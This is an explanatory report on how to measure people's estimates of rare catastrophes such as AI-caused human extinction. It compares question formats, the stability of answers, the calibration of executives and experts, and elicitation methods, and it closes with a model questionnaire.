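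The designers of the magnifying-glass scale for small probabilities tested its stability by asking 207 people, about half of them university staff and students, to estimate the chances of six events twice, about two weeks apart. The scale's test-retest correlation was 0.55. It gave more stable answers than a "1 in X" blank, as did two ordinary lines, one labelled in words and the other in numbers. The public's answers to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's odds question may therefore be less stable than their percentage answers, as well as far lower.

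A scale with only verbal options can make people's beliefs look more stable, and more coherent, than they are. Someone who believes the chance of extinction is 3% one month and 1 in 100,000 the next can answer "very unlikely" both times, even though their estimate has fallen by a factor of 3,000.

### Opinions about AI over four months

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a good benchmark for the stability of opinions about AI. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania centre interviewed American adults in February and March 2026, then interviewed 1,241 of them, 93% of the original sample, again in June and July.

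| Question | Test-retest correlation |
|---|---|
| How much the person has heard about AI | 0.56 |
| How often they used AI in the past month | 0.66 |
| Whether AI's impact on the US over the next ten years will be positive or negative | 0.64 |
| Whether they support new data centres in their area | 0.55 |

People answered these questions by choosing from a few worded options, such as "somewhat negative", rather than giving a probability, and none of the questions mentioned extinction. The question about the next ten years is the closest to a forecast, and people's answers to it were about as stable as their reports of how often they used AI. The correlation for that question leaves out more than a tenth of the panel, probably because those people were not sure at one of the interviews, so it may overstate how stable the public's answers are.

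The averages changed by very different amounts on two questions with similar correlations. The share of all adults who expected a negative impact fell slightly, from 42% to 39%, while opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%. The correlation for the data centre question was only a little lower. The rise in opposition was just as large among people interviewed twice, so it came from people changing their minds.

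If researchers repeated an extinction question after four months and found a correlation near 0.6 between the two sets of answers, they could conclude that the answers were about as stable as ordinary opinions on AI. The correlation would also be higher than the stock-market question's after half an hour. Neither comparison would show that the answers were stable if a few very high ones had inflated the correlation.

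### Error or learning?

When people change their answers within half an hour, we can safely attribute the changes to error. Over four months, they may also change their answers because they have learned something. With only two interviews, a correlation of 0.64 could mean that beliefs are fixed and the answers are noisy, or that the answers are accurate and many beliefs have changed.

If the Annenberg researchers interviewed everyone again in October, they could separate error from real changes in belief. Let *R* be the correlation that error alone would allow, and *s* the correlation between people's true beliefs at one interview and at the next. If both stay constant, the correlation between answers is *R* × *s* for neighbouring interviews and *R* × *s*² for February and October, because beliefs have had twice as long to change but the error in each answer has not grown.

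| Correlation, February to June | Correlation, February to October | *R* | *s* | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 | Noisy answers, fixed beliefs |
| 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.78 | Some of each |
| 0.64 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.64 | Accurate answers, changing beliefs |

Researchers can also detect learning by comparing answers given before and after sudden news. Interviews for the Health and Retirement Study ran from February 2008 to February 2009, and the stock market crashed in October 2008. Hudomiet, Kézdi and Willis (2010) showed that the date of a person's interview was largely unrelated to their past expectations about the market. They could therefore attribute differences between people interviewed before and after the crash to events rather than random error. A weekly poll on extinction could allow the same comparison around news such as the warnings of September 2026.

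Few published studies have asked the same non-forecasters the same extinction question twice. The public sample in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered twice, but in different formats. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes closer, because people answered an identical question before and after a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. In between, they heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; a 35-minute conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments; and questions from the audience.

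About 180 people attended, and the organisers could match the answers to both surveys for 89 of them. Respondents chose one of seven probability bands for "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which the organisers report as a rise from 50% to 70%. That overstates the change, because a median that crosses the edge of a band jumps to the next midpoint. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same band both times.

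Of the others, 29 raised their answers and six lowered theirs. Random error should move about as many people up as down, so perhaps six of the 29 increases were also error. That leaves about 23 people, a quarter of the sample, whose answers the event probably raised. This estimate is rough because people could remember their answers from an hour earlier, which would hide some of the error that a later retest would reveal.

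| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Learning would explain why newcomers moved most, since the arguments were new to them. But people with non-attitudes should also be the easiest to move, because they have no settled belief to defend. The newcomers became more confident too, which fits either explanation, since people can be confident in an opinion they formed an hour ago. Another survey some weeks later could have shown whether the new answers lasted.

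The sample was also far from typical. Its members chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and those who left early or skipped the later survey may have been less persuaded. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have raised their answers because they had just heard someone argue for a high one. No comparison group answered twice without hearing the talk. Even if people changed their answers because they took in new arguments, the change doesn't show that their later answers were more accurate.

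### The same question with different people

Most evidence about trends in concern over extinction comes from surveys that ask different people each time. The polling firm YouGov has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in total. That November, the total was 43% of 1,989 adults (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). By late 2024 it had fallen to 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults reported by the trade site MarketingProfs. YouGov later found that concern had risen since March 2025.

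The wording stayed the same, so a change of verb can't explain these movements. The surrounding questions can still affect the answers, and in April 2023 this question was the last of three. The larger limitation is that such a series measures only the net change in a population.

A steady percentage across polls doesn't show that individuals kept the same opinion. According to YouGov, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If both polls had covered the same 100 conservatives, as few as one or as many as 89 of them could have changed sides. The total would be 89 if all 45 who were concerned in 2023 had stopped worrying and 44 others had started.

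The rise in concern among liberals is too large to be ordinary sampling error, and random errors that stay the same size from year to year wouldn't produce it. Some liberals probably did become more concerned, but concern among liberals could also rise without anyone becoming more worried if worried moderates began to call themselves liberals. We would have to interview the same people repeatedly to learn how much of the rise came from changed minds. Even then, we wouldn't know whether liberals had raised their probabilities, since concern also depends on how bad and how close an event seems.

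### How unstable answers weaken other findings

Unstable answers also make it harder to tell what people's beliefs lead them to support. Suppose half the public believes the chance of AI-caused extinction is 20%, and 80% of them support a strict law on AI. The other half believes the chance is 2%, and 40% of them support the law. The true gap in support is 40 percentage points.

Now suppose that each person has a one-in-four chance of giving the other group's number in a survey. Of the people who answer 20%, three-quarters believe it, so support among them is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. Support among the people who answer 2% is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 20, although nobody's beliefs or policy views have changed. The average probability is 11% in every survey, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

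The general formula for this weakening, which statisticians call attenuation, is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the test-retest correlations that error alone would produce for the two questions. Suppose the true correlation between people's probability of extinction and their support for regulation is 0.6. If the probability question is as unstable as the stock-market question (0.47), and the policy question is as unstable as Annenberg's question about data centres (0.55), the pollster will observe a correlation of only about 0.3. The second figure is probably too pessimistic, because some of the Annenberg panel really changed their minds, but with a perfectly stable policy question the result would still be only about 0.4.

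In *Retirement Expectations*, Kézdi and Shapiro (2021) found that people's stated chances of working until a given age were excellent predictors of when they retired, but that error in the answers substantially weakened the relationship. After they corrected for this error, many other facts relevant to retirement added little to the prediction.

An analysis that doesn't correct for inconsistent answers can attribute some of a belief's predictive power to a more stable characteristic. People report their political party much more consistently than they would report a probability of extinction. If a poll finds that party predicts support for AI regulation better than the probability does, part of the reason may be that party is easier to measure.

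The correction assumes that the errors in the two answers are unrelated, but someone who has just read a frightening article may give both a higher probability and stronger support for regulation than usual. The correction would then exaggerate the link between the two. It also requires a test-retest correlation for the extinction question itself, from people who did not hear a persuasive talk between the two surveys. A correlation borrowed from questions about shares or survival is only a guess.

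## Do executives and subject experts answer better than the public?

Members of the public often change their answers within half an hour, and move them by orders of magnitude when the question format changes. People who make forecasts at work, or who study the danger, might do better. Executives are the easiest group to check, because researchers have collected thousands of their forecasts about the coming year and compared them with what happened.

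### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Every quarter, Duke University asks American chief financial officers what return they expect over the next year from the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The executives also complete the sentence "There is a 1-in-10 chance the actual return will be less than ___%" and a matching sentence for "greater than". The two figures form an 80% range. If the executives are well calibrated, the actual return should fall inside their ranges 80% of the time, below them 10% of the time, and above them 10% of the time.

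Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, compared more than 13,300 of these forecasts, made between 2001 and 2011, with what the market did.

| | Return below the range | Return inside the range | Return above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect calibration | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| All forecasts | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| Forecasts from the calm years, June 2003 to November 2006 | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
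| Forecasts from quarters when traders expected large price swings | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

Bad results that the executives gave a 1 in 10 chance happened about three times in ten. Their predicted ranges for returns were about 14.5 percentage points wide on average, while the middle 80% of one-year returns between 1950 and 2011 covered 42.2 points. In the calm years, returns fell below the range only about half as often as the executives expected, so anyone who checked only those years would have concluded that the executives worried too much about losses.

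Weak arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the narrow ranges. The researchers asked the executives how many years it takes $1 to grow to $1 million if it doubles every year, and 54% came within a year of the right answer, 20. Those who did worse did not give narrower ranges. The same problem appeared in a Japanese study that Ben-David and colleagues describe, in which chief executives' 80% ranges also contained the outcome 36.3% of the time.

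Finance chiefs can check their forecasts of the market's return when the year ends. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed individual executives through repeated surveys to see whether they learned from their misses. After a miss, executives widened their next forecast range by about 2 points on average, from a starting width of about 12. At that rate, an executive would need about 14 misses to reach the historical width of roughly 40 points. But the adjustments shrank with each miss, from 3 points after the first to none by the ninth, and the executives who started with the worst calibration adjusted least. In the surveys from late 2011 onwards, only 24% of returns fell inside the ranges.

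The executives' central forecasts were much better. They expected an average return of about 5%, which is what the market delivered over the same period, but they badly misjudged how far returns could stray from the most likely result.

### Managers and their own firms

Managers might do better with a quantity they know well. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the monthly Survey of Business Uncertainty with economists from the University of Chicago and Stanford (Altig, Barrero and colleagues, 2019, *Surveying Business Uncertainty*). Each manager names five possible growth rates for the firm's sales over the next four quarters, from lowest to highest, and gives each one a probability. Because managers choose the outcomes themselves, the questionnaire gives them no hint about what is normal, unlike the lists of answers in most polls.

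The managers handled the format well. *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs* (Barrero, 2019) reports that in more than 90% of responses, the probabilities added up to 100% even before the survey's software required it. But when early versions of the survey asked for future sales in dollars, respondents added or dropped digits and confused thousands with millions, so the designers switched to growth rates. Such errors would be hard to spot in a survey that asks for odds such as 1 in 30 million.

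Managers' forecasts were informative. Firms whose managers expected faster growth did grow faster, and the forecasts accounted for about 15% of the differences between firms in sales growth. On average, managers expected growth of 4.0% and got 5.4%, so they weren't too optimistic. Those who expressed more uncertainty made larger errors, so their stated uncertainty was informative too. *Business-Level Expectations and Uncertainty*, by Bloom, Davis and colleagues, reports a survey of 35,000 American factories in which managers' forecasts for their own plants beat those of statistical models.

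But the managers were as overconfident as the finance chiefs. The probabilities they gave implied that their forecasts would miss by 3.5 percentage points on average, but the forecasts missed by 18.3 points. Barrero found that managers underestimated the chance of ordinary misses of 10 to 20 points, so a few extreme results didn't cause the gap.

Managers know their own customers and order books, which helps them predict whether sales will rise or fall. Finance chiefs have no comparable knowledge of the stock market, and their forecasts of its yearly return were unrelated to the actual return. This is little reason to fault them, since share prices already reflect most of what investors know. Both surveys ask about the coming year, and everyone learns the result when it ends, so the horizon and the feedback don't explain the difference between them. Questions about extinction differ from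 both surveys because they concern an unfamiliar event decades away and offer no feedback.

Comparing answers with outcomes also lets researchers correct them. Barrero found that managers underestimated their average error by about 15 points whether they said they were fairly sure or very unsure, so an economist can add roughly that amount to the error managers expect. Estimates of extinction risk can't be corrected this way because there are no outcomes to compare them with.

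### Investors and the next crash

A stock market crash is much more like a rare catastrophe than an ordinary year of returns is. Since 1989, the economist Robert Shiller has asked wealthy individuals and institutional investors, such as fund managers, for the probability of a "catastrophic stock market crash" in the United States within six months. The examples in the question are the crashes of 28 October 1929, when the market fell 12.8% in a day, and 19 October 1987, when it fell 22.6%.

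The average answer is 19.3%, while the historical chance is 1.7%, according to *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2024). There were two such crashes in the 59 years from October 1929 to the end of 1988, or about 118 half-years, which gives the same 1.7%. Two events are too few for a precise estimate, but even an average of seven crashes over that period would make the chance only about 6% per half-year. If 19% had been right, the United States should have had about ten crashes between 1989 and 2015, but it had none.

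As in polls about extinction, a few very high answers raise the mean. *Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys* (Kim, 2016) gives a median of 10% for 1989 to 2015, which is still about six times the historical rate.

Professional investors did only slightly better than private investors at estimating the chance of a stock market crash. Chicago Booth's *Why You’re Wrong about a Future Stock Market Collapse* reports that both groups put it far above the historical rate. In July 2025, 40% of professionals and 30% of private investors put the chance below 10%, according to figures published by the investment firm Elm Wealth (2025), so most professionals still answered 10% or more.

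The wording of the question doesn't seem to explain the high answers. Goetzmann and colleagues tried four versions on 500 people online. One version left out "catastrophic" and called the crash a "decline", and another replaced the two historical dates with "of 20%". The average answer barely changed. But all four versions asked for a percentage, so the test doesn't show how investors would have answered in odds. Elm Wealth's poll in December 2025 got an average of about 30%, although it defined a crash quite differently. Elm Wealth wondered whether most people treat any crash as the same event.

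Feelings seem to affect the answers. Investors gave different probabilities after a moderate earthquake near their home, or after someone nearby won a large lottery prize, though neither has any bearing on share prices. The change depended on whether the news was bad or good. Investors who gave high probabilities were more inclined to sell their shares, so their answers reflected their attitude to the market, even if those answers were poor estimates of the risk.

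Traders do better as a group. They can buy options, contracts that pay out if the market falls below a given level, and the price of an option shows roughly how likely buyers and sellers think the fall is. Between 1996 and 2020, option prices implied an average chance of about 6.2% that the market would fall by at least 15% within six months, close to how often it had done so. Investors in the survey put the chance of a one-day crash three times higher, even though a fall in a single day should be less likely than one spread over six months.

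Finance chiefs made the opposite mistake and underestimated the chance of a crash. Their average answers in the Duke survey were an expected return of 5.8% and a standard deviation of 5.5 points. If returns followed a bell curve, those answers would imply a chance of about 1 in 700,000 that the market falls 20% or more in a year. The same calculation with the market's actual average and standard deviation since 1950 gives about 1 in 50, and real returns have more extreme years than a bell curve predicts. The investors, who also know the market well, overestimated the chance of a crash when the question named it, whereas the finance chiefs almost ruled one out when they had to give the range of outcomes themselves.

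### Executives and global risks

Surveys of executives about global dangers seldom ask for a probability. The Yale poll of chief executives, for example, asked when AI might have the potential to destroy humanity, but not how likely it was to do so. The best-known such survey is in the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report, published each January. The 2026 edition surveyed more than 1,300 people from business, universities, governments, international organisations and civil society.

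Respondents rate how severe each risk is likely to be over the next two years and the next ten, on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high), and the Forum ranks the risks by average rating. Extreme weather ranked first over ten years, and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked fifth. A respondent could rate extreme weather 6 because it is certain to do great damage, and AI 6 because it has a small chance of doing far more, and the ratings would not show the difference. The Forum's discussion of AI deals mainly with lost jobs and military uses, and its list of risks doesn't include human extinction.

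The Forum also asked about the outlook for the next ten years, and 40% of respondents chose the gloomiest option, "global catastrophic risks looming", for environmental risks, compared with 18% for geopolitical risks and 12% for technological ones. Those answers show which subjects worry well-informed people most, but not how many of the 12% had in mind anything like the deaths of a tenth of humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's definition of a catastrophe.

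### AI experts and superforecasters

The 2022 tournament did ask for probabilities. The next table shows the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by each of three dates, for each group of participants and for the public sample that answered in percentages.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
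| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

All three groups' answers imply a lower yearly risk before 2030 than after. If the yearly risk were constant, the experts' 3% by 2100 would imply about 0.3% by 2030, but their answer was about 15 times lower. The public's answer for 2030 was about 200 times lower than a constant risk would imply, and the superforecasters' was about 400 times lower. The public's medians for 2050 and 2100 are very close to the experts', so a reader could not tell from those numbers alone which group had studied AI.

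The medians don't show how much people within each group disagreed. Among the 88 superforecasters who gave a probability for 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding those who answered exactly zero. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, but their answers for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude. Superforecasters have had little practice in telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a billion, and they disagree about probabilities that small.

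The experts and superforecasters failed to persuade each other, which Karger and colleagues say would be puzzling if participants had been patiently weighing evidence. They suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that supported what they already thought, and did so more freely when the outcomes were too distant to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

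The pattern is less clear in the medians. The gap between AI experts and superforecasters grows from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 points for 2100, but the ratio between their medians shrinks from 200 to 8. The groups therefore seem to nearly agree about 2030 in percentage points, but to differ widely in orders of magnitude.

### Who chooses to answer?

A group's median depends heavily on who is in it when answers vary this widely. Suppose 29 experts give answers spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%. Their median is about 3%, much like that of the real experts. Adding ten people who put the chance below 0.1% would lower the median to about 0.9%. If the ten were instead close to certain of extinction, the median would rise to about 11%.

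Expert panels are rarely random samples. People who think AI could kill everyone have a strong reason to work on it and to answer questions about it. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 researchers put the chance of extinction at 1% and the other 100 put it at 30%. If 5% of the first group and half of the second reply to a survey, the median of the 95 replies is 30%, although the median for all 1,000 is 1%.

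Some sceptics also refuse to give a number. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, has instead said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction. Surveys that accept only probabilities leave such people out.

In a February 2026 survey, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Attendees are among the people most concerned about these risks, and the 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nine answered 70% or more, and the lowest answer, 5%, was about 13 times the superforecasters' median for 2100.

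Part of the difference comes from the question, which covers much more than extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said need not be bad. Another did not count humanity as disempowered if human preferences still had a major influence on the world. AI had also advanced a great deal since the tournament, and the median respondent expected that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

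Selection probably accounts for much of the rest. These people had chosen careers in reducing existential risk, been invited to the meeting, and agreed to publish their answers. One critic estimated that the invitees represented only about 30% of the range of thinking in the field. The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 were a much broader group, and their median for a similar outcome was 5%. They had less reason to have thought hard about the subject, so their lower number isn't necessarily better.

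Low response rates are less of a worry when researchers have other information about the people who don't reply. Only 5% to 8% of the finance chiefs answered the Duke survey, but Ben-David and colleagues could compare the firms that took part with public records of other firms. They found no sign that overconfident executives were more likely to reply. Records of AI researchers' jobs and publications can show whether a sample is typical in those respects, but not whether its members' fear of extinction is typical.

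### Which kinds of expertise carry over?

Experience teaches managers which result is most likely, but very little about how wrong they could be. Questions about extinction are entirely about unlikely results. Someone who has worked on AI for 20 years may have an excellent sense of what next year's systems will do but no special ability to tell a 3% chance of disaster from a 0.03% chance. Even on the tournament questions that had resolved by 2025, experts as a whole did no better than superforecasters.

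The evidence from finance doesn't show whether AI experts' estimates are likely to be too high or too low. Investors' answers for a named disaster were ten times too high, which suggests that AI experts might exaggerate too. But finance chiefs left real disasters out of their ranges, which suggests that AI experts might underestimate the risk. The tournament's question named the disaster, so the investors are the closer comparison. However, the investors had a record to consult and ignored it, while AI experts have no such record, so we can't tell whether they are exaggerating.

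When people know how often an event happens, their probability estimates reflect it. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probability for extinction from natural causes, a rate that can be estimated from geological evidence. Option traders, who had money at stake and a long series of prices to learn from, came close to the historical frequency of large market falls.

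Forecasting skill partly carries over to rare catastrophes. Superforecasters adjust their answers to the date in the question and usually start from how often similar things have happened. These habits protect them from some of the errors that inflate the public's answers, but their estimates of very small probabilities still differ from one another. Subject experts are more likely to know the ways a disaster could happen. Forecasters who have never heard of one of those ways will leave it out of their estimate, however good their record on elections and wars.

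## How should a question about a rare catastrophe be asked?

Knowing a field well doesn't make people good at judging small probabilities, so pollsters can't rely on better-informed respondents alone. They have more control over how they ask the question. Each of the five formats has weaknesses, but researchers have developed ways to reduce particular errors, and a pollster can use several of these methods in one questionnaire.

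### What each format can and can't do

The table compares question formats for rare catastrophes. "Missing" means there is little or no direct evidence on that point.

| Format | Smallest probability | Coherence check | Stability | Burden | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | None stated; each person sets a threshold | Only flat contradictions | Missing | Light | The share who say yes is the probability |
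| Worded scale | One phrase covers everything below about 1% | Only flat contradictions | 0.55 to 0.66 over four months for opinions about AI; missing for catastrophes | Light | Everyone means the same thing by "moderate" |
| Time period | None; the answer is a date | Only the order of dates | Missing | Missing | "Could happen by then" means "will happen by then" |
| Percentage | About 1%, unless people use decimals | Full | 0.36 to 0.47 after half an hour for share prices; missing for catastrophes | Moderate | "50" always means an even chance |
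| Odds | No lower limit | Full, except for an event and its opposite | Lower than for a marked line after two weeks; missing for catastrophes | Heavy | A bigger X means a bigger chance |

The stability figures are test-retest correlations. They come from different questions asked at different intervals, so they can't be used to rank the formats.

The layout of a percentage question partly determines how low people's answers go. When the designers of the magnifying-glass scale asked people for their chance of having sextuplets, the median answer was 1 in 100 on an ordinary line and 1 in 100,000 on the line with the magnifying glass. Answers about common events, such as catching a cold, didn't change. But a line that is ordinary in one part and logarithmic in another can confuse people, according to *An example of magnifying effect on a risk scale*, from IMI PROTECT, a European project on the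 safety of medicines. They may think that cutting a risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 achieves no more than cutting it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, although the first cut prevents ten times as much harm.

### How professionals question experts

Risk analysts often need probabilities for events with little data, such as volcanic eruptions, and get them through expert elicitation, a structured way of questioning specialists. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many elicitations, discusses when they are worthwhile in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014).

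In a related talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan advises interviewers to ask for the best estimate last, because people who start with one don't adjust far enough from it. In Morgan's example, a colleague says the drive to the airport takes 45 minutes at most. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute trip that ended in a missed flight, and raises the maximum to 65. Asking for the usual time first would probably have produced a narrower range.

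*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes three formal methods that the European Food Safety Authority recommends. In one of them, the Sheffield method, four to eight experts meet with a trained facilitator, agree on an exact definition of the quantity, and review a dossier of evidence. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values before giving a central estimate. The experts then compare answers, discuss their reasons, and try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would conclude.

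In Cooke's method, experts work separately and also answer "seed" questions whose answers the researcher knows. Those who do well on the seed questions get more weight. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each one.

O'Hagan thinks nobody can say which method is most accurate, because a fair test would need many experts, assigned to the methods at random, and true answers to compare with their estimates. Cooke's method has the most evidence behind it. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) cite a review that checked predictions from 33 professional studies done after 2006. But these checks compare predictions with the answers to seed questions, not to the questions the researchers wanted answered. Nobody knows which seed questions would be similar enough to questions about extinction to be useful.

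Polls have no facilitator and last only a few minutes, but pollsters can still define the event exactly, ask for a range before a best estimate, and include a question with a known answer. Morgan also warns that elicitation works only where people have the expertise to make predictions, and doubts that they do when the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. That is a reason not to treat poll answers as evidence about the danger itself, but pollsters can use these techniques to learn what people think.

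### A model questionnaire

The questionnaire below is about AI, but a pollster could substitute nuclear war or a pandemic. The words in quotation marks are for respondents, and the rest are instructions for the pollster.

1. **Practice.** "Which of these is the smallest chance: 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000?" Then show everyone: "The smallest is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. If 1,000 people each ran this risk, we would expect it to happen to about one of them."
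2. **Numeracy.** "A lottery ticket has a 1% chance of winning a prize. If 1,000 people each buy one ticket, how many should we expect to win?" The right answer is 10.
3. **Definition.** "Human extinction means that no human being is left alive anywhere. A disaster that leaves survivors does not count, however terrible it is. AI causes extinction if AI systems bring it about, whether they act on their own or people use them to do it."
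4. **Check.** "Suppose AI causes a war that kills nine out of ten people. Does that count as human extinction here?" Offer "yes", "no" and "not sure", and show the definition again to anyone who doesn't answer "no".
5. **Possibility.** "Is it possible that AI will cause human extinction before the end of 2100?" Offer "Yes, even if it is very unlikely", "No, it is impossible" and "I don't know".
   - Ask people who answer "impossible": "Which is closer to your view: there is no chance at all, or there is a chance but it is tiny?" Record "no chance at all" as zero and go to question 9.
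   - Ask people who answer "I don't know": "Would you like to make a rough guess?" Mark the answers of those who agree as guesses. The others go to question 11.
6. **Narrowing.** "Is the chance 1% (1 in 100) or higher, or is it lower than that?" If the person chooses "lower", ask the same question about 0.1% (1 in 1,000), and continue by factors of ten down to 1 in 10 million. Stop when the person chooses "or higher". If the first answer is "1% or higher", ask about 10%. For a random half of the sample, start at 0.001% (1 in 100,000) and move up or down from there.
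7. **Range.** "You may not be sure of the exact chance. What is the lowest chance that seems reasonable to you? What is the highest?" People mark both on a logarithmic line from 1 in a billion to 100%, which displays each mark as a percentage and as odds.
8. **Best estimate.** "Which single point in that range is closest to what you think?"
9. **Second horizon and second cause.** "What is the chance that AI will cause human extinction before the end of 2050?" and "What is the chance that anything at all, including AI, will cause human extinction before the end of 2100?" People make one mark for each on a fresh line, with a separate box for "no chance at all".
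10. **Conflicts.** If the answers break a rule, explain it. For example: "You gave a higher chance for 2050 than for 2100. Anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. Would you like to change either answer?" Keep the original answers as well as any new ones.
11. **Known risk.** "What is the chance that a person living in the United States will die from lightning at some point in their life?" This comes last so that it can't act as a reference event for the other questions.
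12. **Retest.** A month later, ask 300 randomly chosen respondents questions 3 to 8 again, with the same starting number in question 6.

Question 6 gives people two statements to choose from, so there is nothing for them to agree with out of politeness. It also keeps the median accurate when people occasionally press the wrong button. Suppose someone believes the chance is 2 in a million, starts at 1%, and presses the wrong button 5% of the time. Reaching the right band takes five correct answers in a row, which happens with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Since that is more than half, the median of a group of such people will be in the right band.

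The mean isn't protected in this way, because the one person in 20 who makes a mistake on the first answer ends up with an estimate above 1%. Question 8 gives those people a chance to correct the mistake, but some won't notice it.

A retest with 300 people would be enough. At that size, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is precise enough to tell whether the answers are about as stable as answers to the share-price question or much more stable.

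### One respondent, start to finish

Imagine a school cook called Dawn who has heard a little about AI on the news. She gets the practice question right but expects 100 lottery winners instead of 10. She thinks a war that kills nine out of ten people counts as extinction, so the survey shows her the definition of extinction again.

Dawn first chooses "impossible" when asked whether AI could cause extinction by 2100. In the follow-up, she says there is a chance but it is tiny. She chooses "lower" at 1% and again at 0.1%, then "or higher" at 0.01%, which puts her answer between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Her full range is wider, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, and her best estimate is 1 in 5,000.

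Dawn marks 1 in 2,000 for 2050, which is higher than her answer for 2100. She reads the explanation and changes the 2050 figure to 1 in 20,000. She marks 1 in 100 for extinction from any cause, which is consistent with her answer for AI. She puts the chance of dying from lightning at 1 in 10,000, about 30 times too high. This suggests that her small numbers are rough, but it doesn't justify dividing her AI answer by 30.

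A month later, her best estimate for AI is 1 in 1,000, five times higher than before but still within her original range. In a poll that allowed only whole percentages, she would probably have answered 0 both times, and the pollster would have concluded that her opinion had not changed.

### Who has tested these steps?

Nobody has tested this whole questionnaire. The evidence for its parts comes from different groups of people, and few of the studies were about catastrophes.

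| Step | Members of the public or students | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact definition | Missing | Standard practice |
| Training | Missing for one practice question | Standard practice |
| Numeracy questions | Tested as a measure of skill | Not needed for this purpose |
| Follow-up for zero | Tested on flu risk | Missing |
| Higher or lower | A similar method tested on quantities | Proposed for forecasters |
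| Range | Tested on dementia risk | Standard practice |
| Best estimate last | No clear benefit in one experiment | Standard practice |
| Chance to revise | Missing | Clinicians found a similar step helpful |
| Question with a known answer | Missing for this use | Tested in Cooke's method |

The zero follow-up has the most direct evidence. In *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011) asked people for their chance of catching swine flu, and of dying from it if they did, on a line from 0 to 100%. Anyone who answered between 0 and 1% then saw a question with more options in that range. Fewer people stayed at zero, and the revised answers predicted people's attitudes and what they said they did about the disease better than the originals.

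The case for ranges comes partly from a study of dementia risk by Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022). Respondents gave a percentage, said whether it was rounded or approximate, and could then give a more exact number or a range. Those who had rounded or were unsure had at first overstated small probabilities and understated large ones. Their second answers are not necessarily accurate, but a single follow-up removed some of the upward error for small probabilities.

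People don't seem to mind answering with a range. In *Capturing richer information*, people drew an ellipse on a line to show the range of their answer. They rated the method's ease of use at an average of 4.18 on a scale from 1 to 5.

However, a range in everyday words doesn't correspond to a fixed level of confidence. O'Hagan asked people on training courses to imagine driving a taxi to the airport and to give a journey time they were 95% confident of beating or one they were "almost sure" of beating. Whichever question came first, the average answer was about 90 minutes. So pollsters shouldn't describe the range in question 7 as a 95% interval.

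Question 6 resembles a method that Welsh and Begg (2018) tested in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*. Thirty-one students looked at displays of 100 to 300 circles. For each display, they saw ten pairs of numbers, chose the number in each pair that was closer to the true count, and said how sure they were. Software then dropped any values that the student had ruled out. The remaining range contained the true count about 85% of the time, compared with less than 30% when students gave a lowest and highest value directly. The first pair of numbers had no detectable effect on the final estimate.

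In the same experiment, students who gave a best guess before their range did no worse than those who gave only a range. Morgan's advice to ask for the best estimate last is common among professionals, but this experiment doesn't show that it helps ordinary respondents.

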